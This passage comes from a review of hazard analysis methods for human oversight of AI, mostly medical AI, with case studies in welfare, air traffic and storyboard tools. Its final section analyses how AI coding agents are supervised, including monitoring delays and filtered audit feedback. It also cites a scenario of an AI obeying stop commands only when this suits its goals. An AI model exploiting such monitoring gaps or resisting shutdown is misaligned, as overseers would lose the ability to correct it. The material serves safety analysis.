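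Aftab also interviewed stakeholders about the completed analysis, and human review as a safety control was one of the six themes that emerged. The interviews can show whether people who know the system find the hazards realistic, but not how often a supervisor catches a mistake. The thesis is also not an independent test of York's approach, because Aftab's supervisor, Habli, co-authored both AMLAS and SACE.

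### What the rules require of the human part

Manufacturers of medical devices generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. Its 2019 edition requires them to identify hazards in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, control the risks, and verify that the controls work. It ranks safer design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. A warning in the manual that the 18% figure already reflects treatment would be the weakest kind of control, and a screen that shows the risk without treatment would be stronger. Manufacturers must also collect and review information once the device is in use, which could reveal that staff have changed how they respond to the device.

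A companion standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability engineering. It defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. This includes a doctor misreading a score and a nurse not responding to one. The manufacturer must identify situations in which such errors could cause harm, and evaluate the final user interface with them in mind. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring direct evidence about the doctor. But manufacturers normally do this evaluation before release, before users have had time to get used to the alert.

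The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse and those found through monitoring. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output and overriding it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 72 covers monitoring after a system reaches the market. Gigiu cites Articles 61 and 62 for this, following the numbering in the Commission's 2021 draft.

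The duties in Articles 9 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices, so in December 2026 a developer of the sepsis alert has no duty under them. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest.

Once it applies, Article 14 will require the provider to make oversight possible, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs the overseer must catch. A screen that explains the score and has an override button might satisfy much of the article even if tired doctors on the ward almost never use the button. A safety case that relies on those doctors needs stronger evidence than compliance with the article.

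### A claim about the doctor

Suppose the hospital's safety case contains the claim "the doctor will catch wrong scores". Nobody could test this claim because it leaves out which errors the doctor will catch, how many and how quickly. A better claim would be that when the model gives a low score to a patient with developing sepsis, staff start treatment in time in at least 80% of cases. The context would include the ward, the staffing at night, the alert threshold and the version of the model. The team could then divide the claim into smaller ones.

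| Smaller claim | Hazard analysis that could supply it | Study that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff examine patients who trigger no alert | FRAM, from interviews about ordinary nights | Observation of rounds before and after the hospital installs the alert |
| The doctor understands what the score means | STPA, from scenarios about false beliefs | A test in which doctors explain a score of 18% in their own words |
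| The doctor has up-to-date evidence that does not come from the model | STPA, from the feedback the doctor needs | An audit of which results were available at the time of each decision |
| The doctor looks at that evidence and acts on it | SHERPA, from the error "check omitted", and STPA, from scenarios in which the doctor has the right information | A simulation with planted wrong scores |
| All this stays true after a year of use and after retraining | STPA, with the developers in the diagram | Repeated tests, and comparison with a hold-out group |

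The second row shows why the hazard analysis has to come first. Stefanakos and colleagues note that STPA also considers errors or omissions in the procedures and documentation that operators rely on. Such an omission could lead the doctor to misread the 18%, if the developers sent the retrained model to the ward with a note that did not mention treatment. A test of doctors who had just read a clear explanation would then be little evidence of how doctors who had received only that note would read the figure.

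The simulation in the fourth row needs a comparison group of doctors who see the same patients without a score. Otherwise, the team cannot tell whether a wrong score misled the doctors or the cases were simply hard. It also needs enough cases. If doctors catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the result is exactly 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. At the lower end, staff miss 37% of the cases the model missed. To keep the joint miss rate at 6%, the model could then miss only 16% of all cases, instead of the 30% that the original claim allowed:

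0.06 / 0.37 = 0.16

The uncertainty is greater still if the 30 decisions come from only a few doctors, because one careless or unusually careful doctor would affect several results. Doctors who know they are in a study may also check more carefully than they would on a night shift.

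## Case studies of single medical AI systems

Much of the published evidence on how these methods handle medical AI comes from case studies, in which a team applies a method to one system, reports the hazards it found and proposes design changes. A case study can show that the method is workable and what sort of problem it finds. It usually can't show whether another method would have done better, because the team makes no comparison. It often can't show whether the listed hazards are the ones that later injure patients, because the system is still a prototype.

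### A diagnosis system that explains its answers

Hagiwara and colleagues ranked STPA as the most explicit method for modelling human-AI interaction and applied it to computer-aided diagnosis, in which a model classifies a medical image and a clinician makes the diagnosis. The control structure connects the clinician, the diagnosis system and a module that explains the system's output. The clinician runs the system, asks it for clarification, verifies the output and makes the final decision. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment appear only in dotted lines because the team limited its analysis to interactions between the clinician and the system.

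The team listed five hazards:

- The clinician relies too heavily on the system.
- The clinician has an aversion to algorithms.
- The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between the clinician and the system breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output.

Leveson and Thomas would call the first of these a cause rather than a hazard, because it describes one component of the system, as their example of a distracted operator does. Under their rules, a hazard would be that a patient with melanoma goes untreated.

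The wording of the hazards affects the rest of the analysis. Inverting the first hazard gives the constraint that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which no designer can implement. The constraint that patients with melanoma must receive treatment allows other solutions, such as a second reader or a follow-up appointment. The wording also makes the findings partly circular. Hagiwara and colleagues present automation bias and misread explanations as critical hazards that their analysis identified, but their starting list already included both in similar words.

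In the later steps, the team found 12 unsafe control actions. For example, the system may give a misleading diagnosis or an incomplete explanation, and the clinician may fail to check the output or disregard it. The team then wrote 22 loss scenarios to explain these actions. In one, an explanation is technically correct but does not fit the clinician's mental model, so the clinician misreads it.

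Hagiwara and colleagues' claim that their analysis covers "the full space of human-AI interaction failures" in the diagnostic workflow is hard to accept given what they excluded, although they concede in the same sentence that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness. They left out data quality and failures of the algorithm, so the analysis can include a misleading diagnosis but does not trace it to a cause such as a blurred photograph. On the sepsis ward, the same limits would hide the retraining that led to the misleading 18%. Because the analysis does not focus on the patient, analysts also have little reason to ask how a clinician learns that last month's diagnosis was wrong.

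From the unsafe control actions, the team derived six design guidelines and built a prototype interface that follows them.

| Guideline | Problem it addresses | Feature in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Make explanations clear | Clinician misreads an explanation | Structured panels and a short written summary |
| Show the system's status and reliability | Output is late or its confidence unclear | Status indicators and a confidence score |
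| Explain on demand | Clinician cannot get clarification | Buttons and prompts for further explanation |
| Promote calibrated trust | Clinician accepts or rejects output without thought | Reminders to reflect and verify |
| Keep explanations consistent | Explanations conflict | A score for how far the explanations agree |
| Limit mental effort | Clinician is tired or overloaded | Simple layout that includes patient details |

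This traceability is the study's main strength. A developer who wants to remove the agreement score can look up which unsafe action it was meant to prevent. However, the prototype also uses a language model to write the summary and suggest next steps, which goes beyond the analysis. The team analysed only the control actions for diagnosis, clarification, explanation, verification and the final decision. A suggested next step is a new kind of advice, which a clinician could also follow too readily. Hagiwara and colleagues do recognise that clinicians might read the summary and skip the explanations behind it.

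### Does disagreement between explanations signal danger?

The agreement score is the only feature the team tested with data. The test used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and 40 images of moles and melanomas. The idea was that clinicians should be more careful when two methods explain the same classification differently.

The first comparison was between two methods that produce heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the classification. The team divided the area that both maps highlighted by the area that at least one of them highlighted. The mean result was 0.13. If the two maps highlight areas of equal size, this means that they share less than a quarter of each area:

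0.23 / (2 − 0.23) = 0.13

The second comparison was between two methods that estimate the influence of concepts, which are features a person could name, such as an irregular border. Each method produces a list of weights. The mean cosine similarity between the lists was 0.70, where 1 means the weights are in the same proportions.

Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that the concept-based explanations were more consistent, but the two scales are not comparable. Suppose one method gives the border twice the weight of the colour, and the other does the reverse. Their cosine similarity is still high:

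(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

The team counts any score of 0.5 or more as high agreement, so these two methods would meet that threshold even though they rank different features as most important.

The heat maps, by contrast, could produce too many warnings. The team treats a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement, which can trigger a warning. The scores have a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an interface that used this threshold would warn clinicians about more than four images in five, whatever the shape of the distribution. Clinicians would probably soon ignore the warnings, as nurses may ignore a sepsis alert that is usually false.

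In the study's own example, the model classified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma with high confidence. The heat maps' agreement score was 0.363, nearly three times the average for the 40 images. Hagiwara and colleagues present this as a low score that would prompt the clinician to look again, but a clinician who knew the usual range could take it as reassurance about a wrong diagnosis.

The team measured how often the explanations disagreed and inspected some of the low-scoring images, many of which were ambiguous or complex. The paper does not report how many the model got wrong, or whether wrong diagnoses were more common when agreement was low. Forty images would be too few for a firm answer anyway, since a model that was right 85% of the time would make only six errors.

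No clinicians took part either. A low score might lead them to check the image again, but it might also make them doubt a correct diagnosis. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can agree while sharing the same faulty reasoning, and that disagreement does not prove a diagnosis wrong. They plan user studies. For now, the score is an idea for a safeguard, and the heat-map version would need a different threshold before being tested with clinicians.

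### The AI Clinician: making the advice safer

By contrast, an earlier study tested a model's advice in detail, with no doctor using it. The model, called the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It was trained on past records by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to a reward, in this case 90-day survival.

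The AI Clinician's developers limited it to treatment decisions that doctors made fairly often. They explained this in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), where they also called the system "nowhere near ready as a medical device". The limit rules out bizarre doses, but a common decision can still be dangerous.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the system. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, which were to give too much or too little of each treatment. They then searched 984,269 decision points in an American intensive-care database for situations where each hazardous decision was possible.

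| Hazardous decision | Decision points at risk | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum dose of vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| The maximum dose of fluid for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

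In three of the four situations, the original system recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians had made. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a reward that subtracted 30 points whenever a decision matched one of the four descriptions. The team had found the size of this penalty by trial and error.

Clinicians made hazardous decisions at 21,489 points, while the original system recommended them at 20,079 and the retrained system at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The retrained system's estimated value, a measure of expected reward, was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues point out that some drop was inevitable because the new reward included penalties. They conclude that retraining made the system safer without harming its performance much.

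The system recommended hazardous decisions 88% as often as clinicians made them, a real but modest improvement. Part of this improvement follows from the study's design, because the team penalised the same decisions that it counted, and it counted them in the training data.

It is also unclear how many of these decisions were mistakes. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill in other ways, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. Some patients may have been near the end of life, and others may have had a condition that called for unusual treatment, such as a brain haemorrhage that required high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues discuss these possibilities but did not measure what happened to patients after each kind of decision. A rule that blocked all four kinds of decision would reduce the count to zero,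 but would sometimes block the right treatment.

This argument compares the system's advice with doctors' decisions in old records, but doesn't model how doctors would respond to the advice. Festor and colleagues left out the deployment stage of AMLAS, where a team would test the system with its users, and say that this should come after more work on past data. They call human factors central to such systems, but the figure of 18,929 applies only if doctors always follow the advice. Results would be better if doctors rejected only the bad recommendations, and worse if the advice led them to abandon correct treatment they had been about to give.

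### What followed for the AI Clinician

The next steps were closer to clinical use. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" of the system in its operational environment. A registry entry from February 2023, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study of the system running in real time in intensive care, with an estimated 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023. It lists the study's status as unknown.

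Several of the same researchers then studied doctors directly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses, read what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and prescribed again. The researchers had made up the recommendations, two of which were unsafe, so the results do not measure how often the AI Clinician is wrong.

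The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate for unsafe advice as 92%, but this includes doctors who did not stop the advice but asked for a second opinion. Counting them as rejections assumes that a senior colleague is available and will object, which may not be true at night.

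A hospital should not use the 83% to support the safety claim proposed earlier for the sepsis alert, even though it is close to the 80% in that claim. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which made them easier to spot, and the doctors were under no time pressure. The doctors also committed to a dose before seeing the advice, whereas ward staff see the alert first.

Doctors in the simulation also rejected safe advice. If a real system gave unsafe advice 5% of the time and doctors behaved the same way, about seven in every eight recommendations they stopped would be safe. Rejecting safe advice might do no harm if the doctors' own choices were equally good, but it would cancel much of the benefit of a system that was better than they were. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, describes one reason for such rejections. Five participants,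 mostly the more experienced ones, judged the advice by whether it matched what they would have done themselves.

Hagiwara and colleagues rely on explanations in the diagnosis interface to make clinicians check a doubtful output. In the simulation, eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. These doctors seem to have recognised bad advice without the explanations, probably because they already had a dose in mind.

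*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a different sepsis model and gives another reason not to judge advice only by past records. The team first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations appeared better than the clinicians' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, where doctors most need help. The team then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical-care doctors.

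Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose a treatment that experts rated optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice, although that difference could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have resulted in 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a dose close to the recommended one but better. A safety argument based on the assumption that doctors either accept or reject a recommendation would leave out these adjustments.

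None of this research shows that the AI Clinician helps patients. Its original developers found lower mortality among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it would have recommended. In November 2026, the review *Precision medicine in sepsis* pointed out that this association does not show that following the model improves outcomes, and called for randomised comparisons.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

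Of the three teams, Stefanakos and colleagues gave people the largest role. They planned the workflow for their mammography robot with radiographers, radiologists, engineers and people with experience of disability, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association. Their diagram of the workflow covers eight phases, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and marks each as automatic, manual or shared. It gave the team a concrete account of the work to analyse, but does not show how radiographers depart from the workflow on a busy day.

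The team wrote 19 requirements for the robot and then looked for hazards, using SHARD to analyse the workflow and STPA to analyse people's actions. The SHARD analysis found many timing problems, such as the arm moving before the patient is ready. Technical faults were the main problem in the early phases, while the later phases had more mismatches between the system's assumptions and what was happening in the room.

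Using STPA, the team identified 35 unsafe actions and rated 19 of them as high hazards. A radiographer might accept the robot's reading of the patient's posture before it has stabilised, or approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins. A patient might move unexpectedly or say nothing about pain. The team also listed seven errors that could happen in any phase, such as forgetting a required step or acting too early.

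Analysing patients separately from staff proved useful because their errors differed. Radiographers' errors mostly involved timing, attention, interpretation and over-reliance, while patients' errors came from discomfort, fear, misunderstanding or difficulty in communicating. A patient may meet the robot only once every three years, so the designers can't rely on patients learning from experience. Patients who are frightened or have trouble speaking need a way to stop the robot with very little effort, which better training for radiographers would not provide. In the diagnosis study's diagram, by contrast, the patient appeared only as a dotted outline.

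The analysis of causes is less detailed. Many entries give only a phrase, such as "automation bias", and do not explain how the radiographer came to hold a false belief. The recommended remedy for automation bias is to encourage human oversight, which gives a designer little guidance. The team also counts patients' involuntary movements as unsafe control actions, although these movements aren't attempts to control anything. The proposed remedy, stopping when the patient moves, is still sensible.

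The analysis nonetheless led the team to revise all 19 requirements and add eight. The robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command in less than a second. Now it must first confirm that the patient is ready and the posture is valid, and the time limit applies only after that. Requests to stop take priority over everything else. One new requirement is that the system must show when an automatic judgement, such as a detected posture, is still provisional, so that a radiographer does not misinterpret it as a confirmed result.

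Some of these changes could create new problems. After any unexpected movement, the system must recheck the posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness before it continues. Repeated checks could keep a patient with frequent spasms in a strenuous position for a long time, or prevent imaging altogether. Stefanakos and colleagues do not report repeating the hazard analysis on the revised requirements, which might reveal such problems.

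The team also pays little attention to feedback over time. The robot keeps a profile of each patient to improve later sessions, but the profile could be three years out of date by the next screening. The team says that stored preferences must not override safety checks, but does not discuss how old those preferences may be. It lists over-trust as a common error, but does not analyse how over-trust might grow as a radiographer completes hundreds of sessions without trouble.

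So far, the team has tested the robot on a weighted mannequin and demonstrated it with one of its own researchers. Stefanakos and colleagues describe their results as a starting point for further testing, not as evidence of assured safety.

### From design changes to safety

All three teams turned an analysis into specific design changes, and a reader can follow the reasoning from the danger to the change. This is good evidence that the methods are useful to designers. The evidence that the changes protect patients is much weaker, because only the AI Clinician team measured the effect of its change, and it measured the model's recommendations rather than the treatment patients received.

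The changes also differ in how much they depend on what the user does. In the diagnosis interface, nearly every feature gives the clinician more information or a reminder to think, so its value depends on how a busy clinician responds. Many of the changes to the mammography robot prevent an unsafe action even if the radiographer is distracted. Engineers can test these safeguards without recruiting users, whereas testing a reminder requires a study with clinicians, preferably one that continues after the novelty has worn off.

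Injuries are usually too rare for a small trial to show whether the robot is safe. If the robot completed 100 sessions without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 sessions without an injury. Before then, the team can test the steps in its argument, for example by checking whether radiographers notice that a posture is provisional and then wait.

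Once a hospital uses such a system, it can compare the original hazard list with its incident reports. This would show which incidents involved dangers that the analysts had foreseen but the safeguards failed to prevent, and which involved dangers that the analysts had missed. Counting the entries on the list would not reveal the missed dangers.

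## Case studies in public services, creative tools and autonomous teams

The medical case studies mostly covered one device and the people next to it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, since revised) applies STPA to three systems in which people have very different roles, and traces each system back to the teams that build it. It also presents a guideline developed from that experience, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

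| System | Person's role | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis in preterm infants, Netherlands | Physician makes the final decision | A meeting with a developer and a data scientist, and a published paper on the model |
| Algorithm that sets insulin doses, Canada | Patient is out of the loop | Regular meetings over several months with two researchers in reinforcement learning |
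| Text-to-image tools for storyboards | Artist uses the tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including developers and artists |

Rismani led all three analyses and divided each system into three parts, such as data collection, model development and clinical use. This produced nine control diagrams.

### How the person's role changes the analysis

The infants' warning system resembles the invented sepsis alert. The hospital was running the infants' system in shadow mode, so it made predictions that clinicians did not use. Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of its clinical use, placing the physician above the system if its use is optional and below it if the hospital requires it. In the second diagram, the alarm is a control action, which can be missing, false, late or too frequent. A hospital could therefore change the control structure by changing its policy on use,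 without changing the software.

The team left nurses and parents out of the diagram to keep it simple. This could be a serious omission, because a nurse or parent beside the incubator may notice a change before the physician does.

In the data-collection part, the team identified the hazard that training data might include features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such data could learn to recognise a physician's suspicion instead of the disease. As with the misleading score of 18%, the records partly reflect what staff did. But the team analysed data collection and clinical use separately, and its summary includes no scenario in which using the warning system changes the data for a later model.

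The main diagram of the insulin system shows the dosing algorithm, the pump and a glucose monitor, with the patient at the bottom. The monitor measures the patient's glucose, but the patient has no direct way to send information to the pump or the algorithm. All 17 unsafe control actions concern the dose, its timing or the glucose readings, and the loss scenarios are mostly technical, such as a faulty sensor or a damaged tube. None describes a patient who feels faint while the monitor shows a normal reading. Because STPA derives feedback from controllers' responsibilities, analysts can easily overlook what a person with no responsibilities might know.

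The diagram of patient care includes people again. A caregiver may misread the device's alerts, or a physician may prescribe the device to an unsuitable patient.

The storyboard analysis covers a filmmaker who uses a text-to-image tool to plan a video for a client. The team found nine unsafe control actions in this use, such as the client giving vague instructions or the filmmaker writing a prompt that the tool cannot interpret. It found more in the earlier stages, with 22 in preparing the training data and 16 in combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures.

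Many of these involve the company's responsible-AI team, which sets requirements, and its product team, which builds the tool. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to finish and delivers its requirements late. The product team uses old filters to meet its launch date, and harmful pictures end up in the training data. The remedy might be a later launch or more reviewers, which the company would not learn from testing the image model.

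### What PHASE adds to STPA

In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps of STPA but adapted how analysts interpret them. Analysts consider losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury. They draw system boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not exactly what the model learns. A component can be a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another. The step on unsafe control actions needed little change. For loss scenarios, PHASE adds cases in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a system can do without a matching change in its safeguards.

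The STPA handbook already defines losses this broadly and lists change over time among its causes, but the explicit mention of retraining is still useful. It would give a hospital a reason to ask what happens after the sepsis alert is first retrained. The hospital would still have to realise that treatment lowers the recorded risk.

The paper claims that PHASE lets analysts find hazards that come from the whole system, account for social causes and harms, trace a harm to the people who could prevent it, and watch for new hazards as the system changes.

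The case studies support the claim about tracing harms fairly well. If the infants' warning system contributed to a misdiagnosis, the diagrams would help an analyst tell whether the cause was a gap in the training data, a badly trained model or a physician who misunderstood the alarm. Different people would have to fix each problem. The claim about change over time has less support, because the sepsis and insulin systems were still in research and the team does not report repeating an analysis after a system changed.

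The same researchers carried out the analyses and judged the method's value. For the text-to-image tools, they compared STPA with FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), an older method for identifying how each part could fail. They found STPA more structured and better at covering hazards from the surrounding context, such as how a company organises development. They describe no such comparison for the sepsis and insulin systems. They recommend that several analysts analyse the same system and compare their lists. This seems feasible, since each part of the storyboard analysis took Rismani 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshop.

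### A welfare decision and the people around it

Some Dutch cities publish algorithm registers, which list the algorithms they use and how they govern them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on whether a citizen qualifies for welfare benefits. The aim was to find out how much of the surrounding system outsiders could reconstruct from the register.

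Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two employees of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city) and two people from civil society organisations. Six joined the mapping workshops. Each received a draft diagram on a large sheet of paper, spent 40 minutes correcting it alone and then discussed it with others. The researchers merged the six maps and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves.

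The merged map extends from the citizen and caseworker up through the city's aldermen and council to the national parliament. Municipal staff added much of the political hierarchy. Civil society staff added ways to complain, including through the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsman's staff added youth support organisations and counsellors, but doubted the value of the exercise because they care more about what happens to a citizen than about how a system works. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

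Suppose Avola uses an out-of-date record and recommends refusing benefits to someone who qualifies, and the caseworker goes along with it. de Troya and colleagues describe this failure in two ways. When they explain their method, the caseworker fails to give a control action that is needed. In their table of results, the caseworker gives an unsafe one by approving the recommendation. In the handbook's format, the two versions would be:

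- The caseworker does not overturn Avola's recommendation when it wrongly advises refusal, so an eligible citizen goes without benefits.
- The caseworker approves Avola's recommendation when it wrongly advises refusal, so an eligible citizen goes without benefits.

Both sentences describe the same event, but the first leads an analyst to ask what discourages caseworkers from overturning a recommendation. A civil society participant suggested that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement in a report, which quality assurance staff then check. The second sentence leads the analyst to ask what the caseworker saw and believed. Caseworkers may think that a tool cannot be wrong if it simply applies the law. An analyst who wrote only the second sentence might recommend training against automation bias and leave the extra paperwork in place.

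Avola is a rule engine whose rules people wrote from the text of the law. It doesn't learn from past cases, so it has no equivalent of the drift from 30% to 18%. An expert could in principle trace a wrong recommendation to a particular rule or record, which is much harder with a learned model. But correct rules applied to wrong data still give wrong advice, and a caseworker can overtrust a rule engine for the same reasons that a doctor overtrusts a sepsis score. The analysis of the caseworker, the complaints and the city's oversight would also apply to a learned model, but it would need additions for uncertain predictions and retraining.

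### Complaints as feedback

Citizens also provide feedback, because a complaint may be the first sign that a refusal was wrong. Complaints go to the caseworker on the case. The city's human-rights assessment of Avola noted that nobody tracked error rates, and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. De Troya and colleagues infer that the city may settle complaints one at a time without noticing a pattern, so nobody asks the contractor to correct the tool.

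For example, suppose Avola wrongly advises refusal in 200 cases a year, caseworkers overturn half of these, and ten of the 100 citizens who are still refused complain. If the complaints are spread over 40 caseworkers, at least 30 would see none, and the others might each treat theirs as an isolated mistake. Someone who read all ten might notice that they involved the same outdated database. Complaints would still reveal little about benefits wrongly granted, because the recipients seldom have a reason to complain.

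The register alone did not show these hazards. It listed the city's impact assessments as done but gave no findings. It also emphasized that a caseworker makes the final decision, but did not describe the conditions in which caseworkers work. De Troya and colleagues add that an ombudsman may be unable to answer a citizen's complaint, and a civil society group may be unable to bring a court case, because neither can find out how well Avola performs.

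Participants clearly enriched the analysis, but the city also gave the researchers another new source, the human-rights assessment, and some of the most specific findings come from it. Nobody tried the same analysis with the documents but without the workshops. No caseworkers took part, so the account of how they make decisions relies on other people's knowledge and earlier research.

### Two decision loops at different speeds

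Caseworkers usually consider one recommendation at a time, but an air traffic controller may receive advice that changes while they are still reading it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a method for analysing such human-machine teams. It builds on earlier work that gives the person and the machine each a loop of four stages: observe, orient (make sense of the situation), decide and act. The two loops can run at different speeds and exchange information at certain points.

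Analysts draw both loops in one diagram and mark every point where information crosses between them. They apply general categories of failure to each crossing, adapt these to the application, and trace causes and effects through the diagram. One set of categories concerns the person's intent. People may use the machine's output as its designer intended, misuse it, abuse it, or stop using it, which the method calls disuse. The other set consists of questions about the machine:

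| Category | Question about the machine |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? |
| Bias | Do unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? |
| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? |
| Uncertainty | How does the machine handle and report its confidence? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the intended conditions? |

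Larwood and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft with a fuel emergency could have landed sooner but a busy controller missed the chance. When an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, the AI's recommendation may keep changing, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. A controller may accept a recommendation without understanding it (misuse) or, after repeated problems, start to ignore the AI (disuse). The analyst traces the problem to two possible causes in the AI: unusual traffic near the limits of its design, or a ranking that flips after small changes in the data.

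If the AI revises its recommendation every 20 seconds and the controller needs 30 seconds to understand one, the recommendation will always have changed by the time the controller is ready to decide. The designers could make the AI keep its recommendation until a clearly better order appears, but then the controller may sometimes act on an order that is no longer the best.

The method would help an analyst connect a property of the model to something a person does. A standard HAZOP leaves that connection to the team. None of the six questions is about speed, although the paired loops make speed easy to examine. Larwood and colleagues leave questions about time for later work, and they provide no evidence from a real system. An analyst would still have to measure how long controllers take to understand the advice.

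### What the supervisor of an AI agent sees

Speed is a bigger problem when an AI agent works alone for hours under a person's supervision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* contains the most detailed hazard analysis of this arrangement. Besides the FRAM model of drifting safeguards, it includes an STPA and a review of control loops described in public documents. The system it analyzes is a typical AI company whose own staff use coding agents, sometimes for day-long tasks. The researchers reconstructed this system from several developers' published reports and safety policies, and from current law.

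| Person | Decision | Feedback they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whether to escalate a suspicious session | Cases that AI monitors have selected and summarised, about 30 minutes after the interaction ends |
| Code reviewer | Whether to accept the agent's code | The code, the agent's explanation, an AI reviewer's comments and some test results |
| Command approver | Whether to allow a restricted command | The command and some context |
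| Incident responder | How far to investigate | Reports from employees and cases from auditors |
| Executive safety officer | Whether to widen or restrict deployment | None specified in the public documents |

Auditors see only tens of cases a week. One hazard the analysis lists is that automated components alone filter important information before it reaches a person, because the person cannot notice what the filter removed. Another is that agents act faster than people can detect and stop a problem.

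An agent that works for eight hours and acts every 20 seconds takes 1,440 actions. If monitoring begins when the session ends and a summary reaches an auditor half an hour later, the first action is by then eight and a half hours old. The auditor may understand the summary perfectly and stop the agent's next session at once, but any harm from this one has already happened. In the STPA, the corresponding unsafe control action is that the oversight team shuts down the agent after it has produced harmful output. Slow feedback or a slow approval procedure could cause this. Companies also use faster safeguards, such as restricted environments and automatic blocks on risky actions.

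The code reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with its code. After reading the explanation, the reviewer may look for what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. The researchers expect this to affect careful reviewers too. A company could ask reviewers to note what the code does before they read the explanation, much as some hospitals might ask doctors to commit to a judgment before they see a score.

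The analysis also finds a feedback loop that develops over time. Agents read the company's existing code before they write more. As their work accumulates, tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agents' own judgments, including any mistakes they make repeatedly. The effect resembles retraining the sepsis alert on records it has influenced, but the standard for judging the agents changes even if nobody retrains them.

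This analysis also treats organisations as controllers, and some control loops lack an owner. In the public documents, the researchers found an executive who may approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no one named as having authority to pause or restrict a model already in use. Companies may have assigned this authority without publishing it. The researchers did not observe anyone at work. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance of the model grouped them into types. The researchers therefore present their results as candidates for a company to check against its own records.

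Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide prompts for a similar analysis. They expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI may work much faster than the person controlling it. One of their scenarios is an AI that obeys a command to stop only when doing so suits its goals. The FRAM model of coding agents excludes such behaviour, because FRAM assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job well.

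The point at which a supervisor reviews an agent's work also affects what they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in one of its later commands. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the supervisor finds out too late to stop it. The paper recommends measuring how often supervisors detect problems and how well they intervene, instead of checking only that an approval button exists. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that users now bear almost all the burden of oversight, and that the way developers build agents makes oversight harder.

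### Losses that people weigh differently

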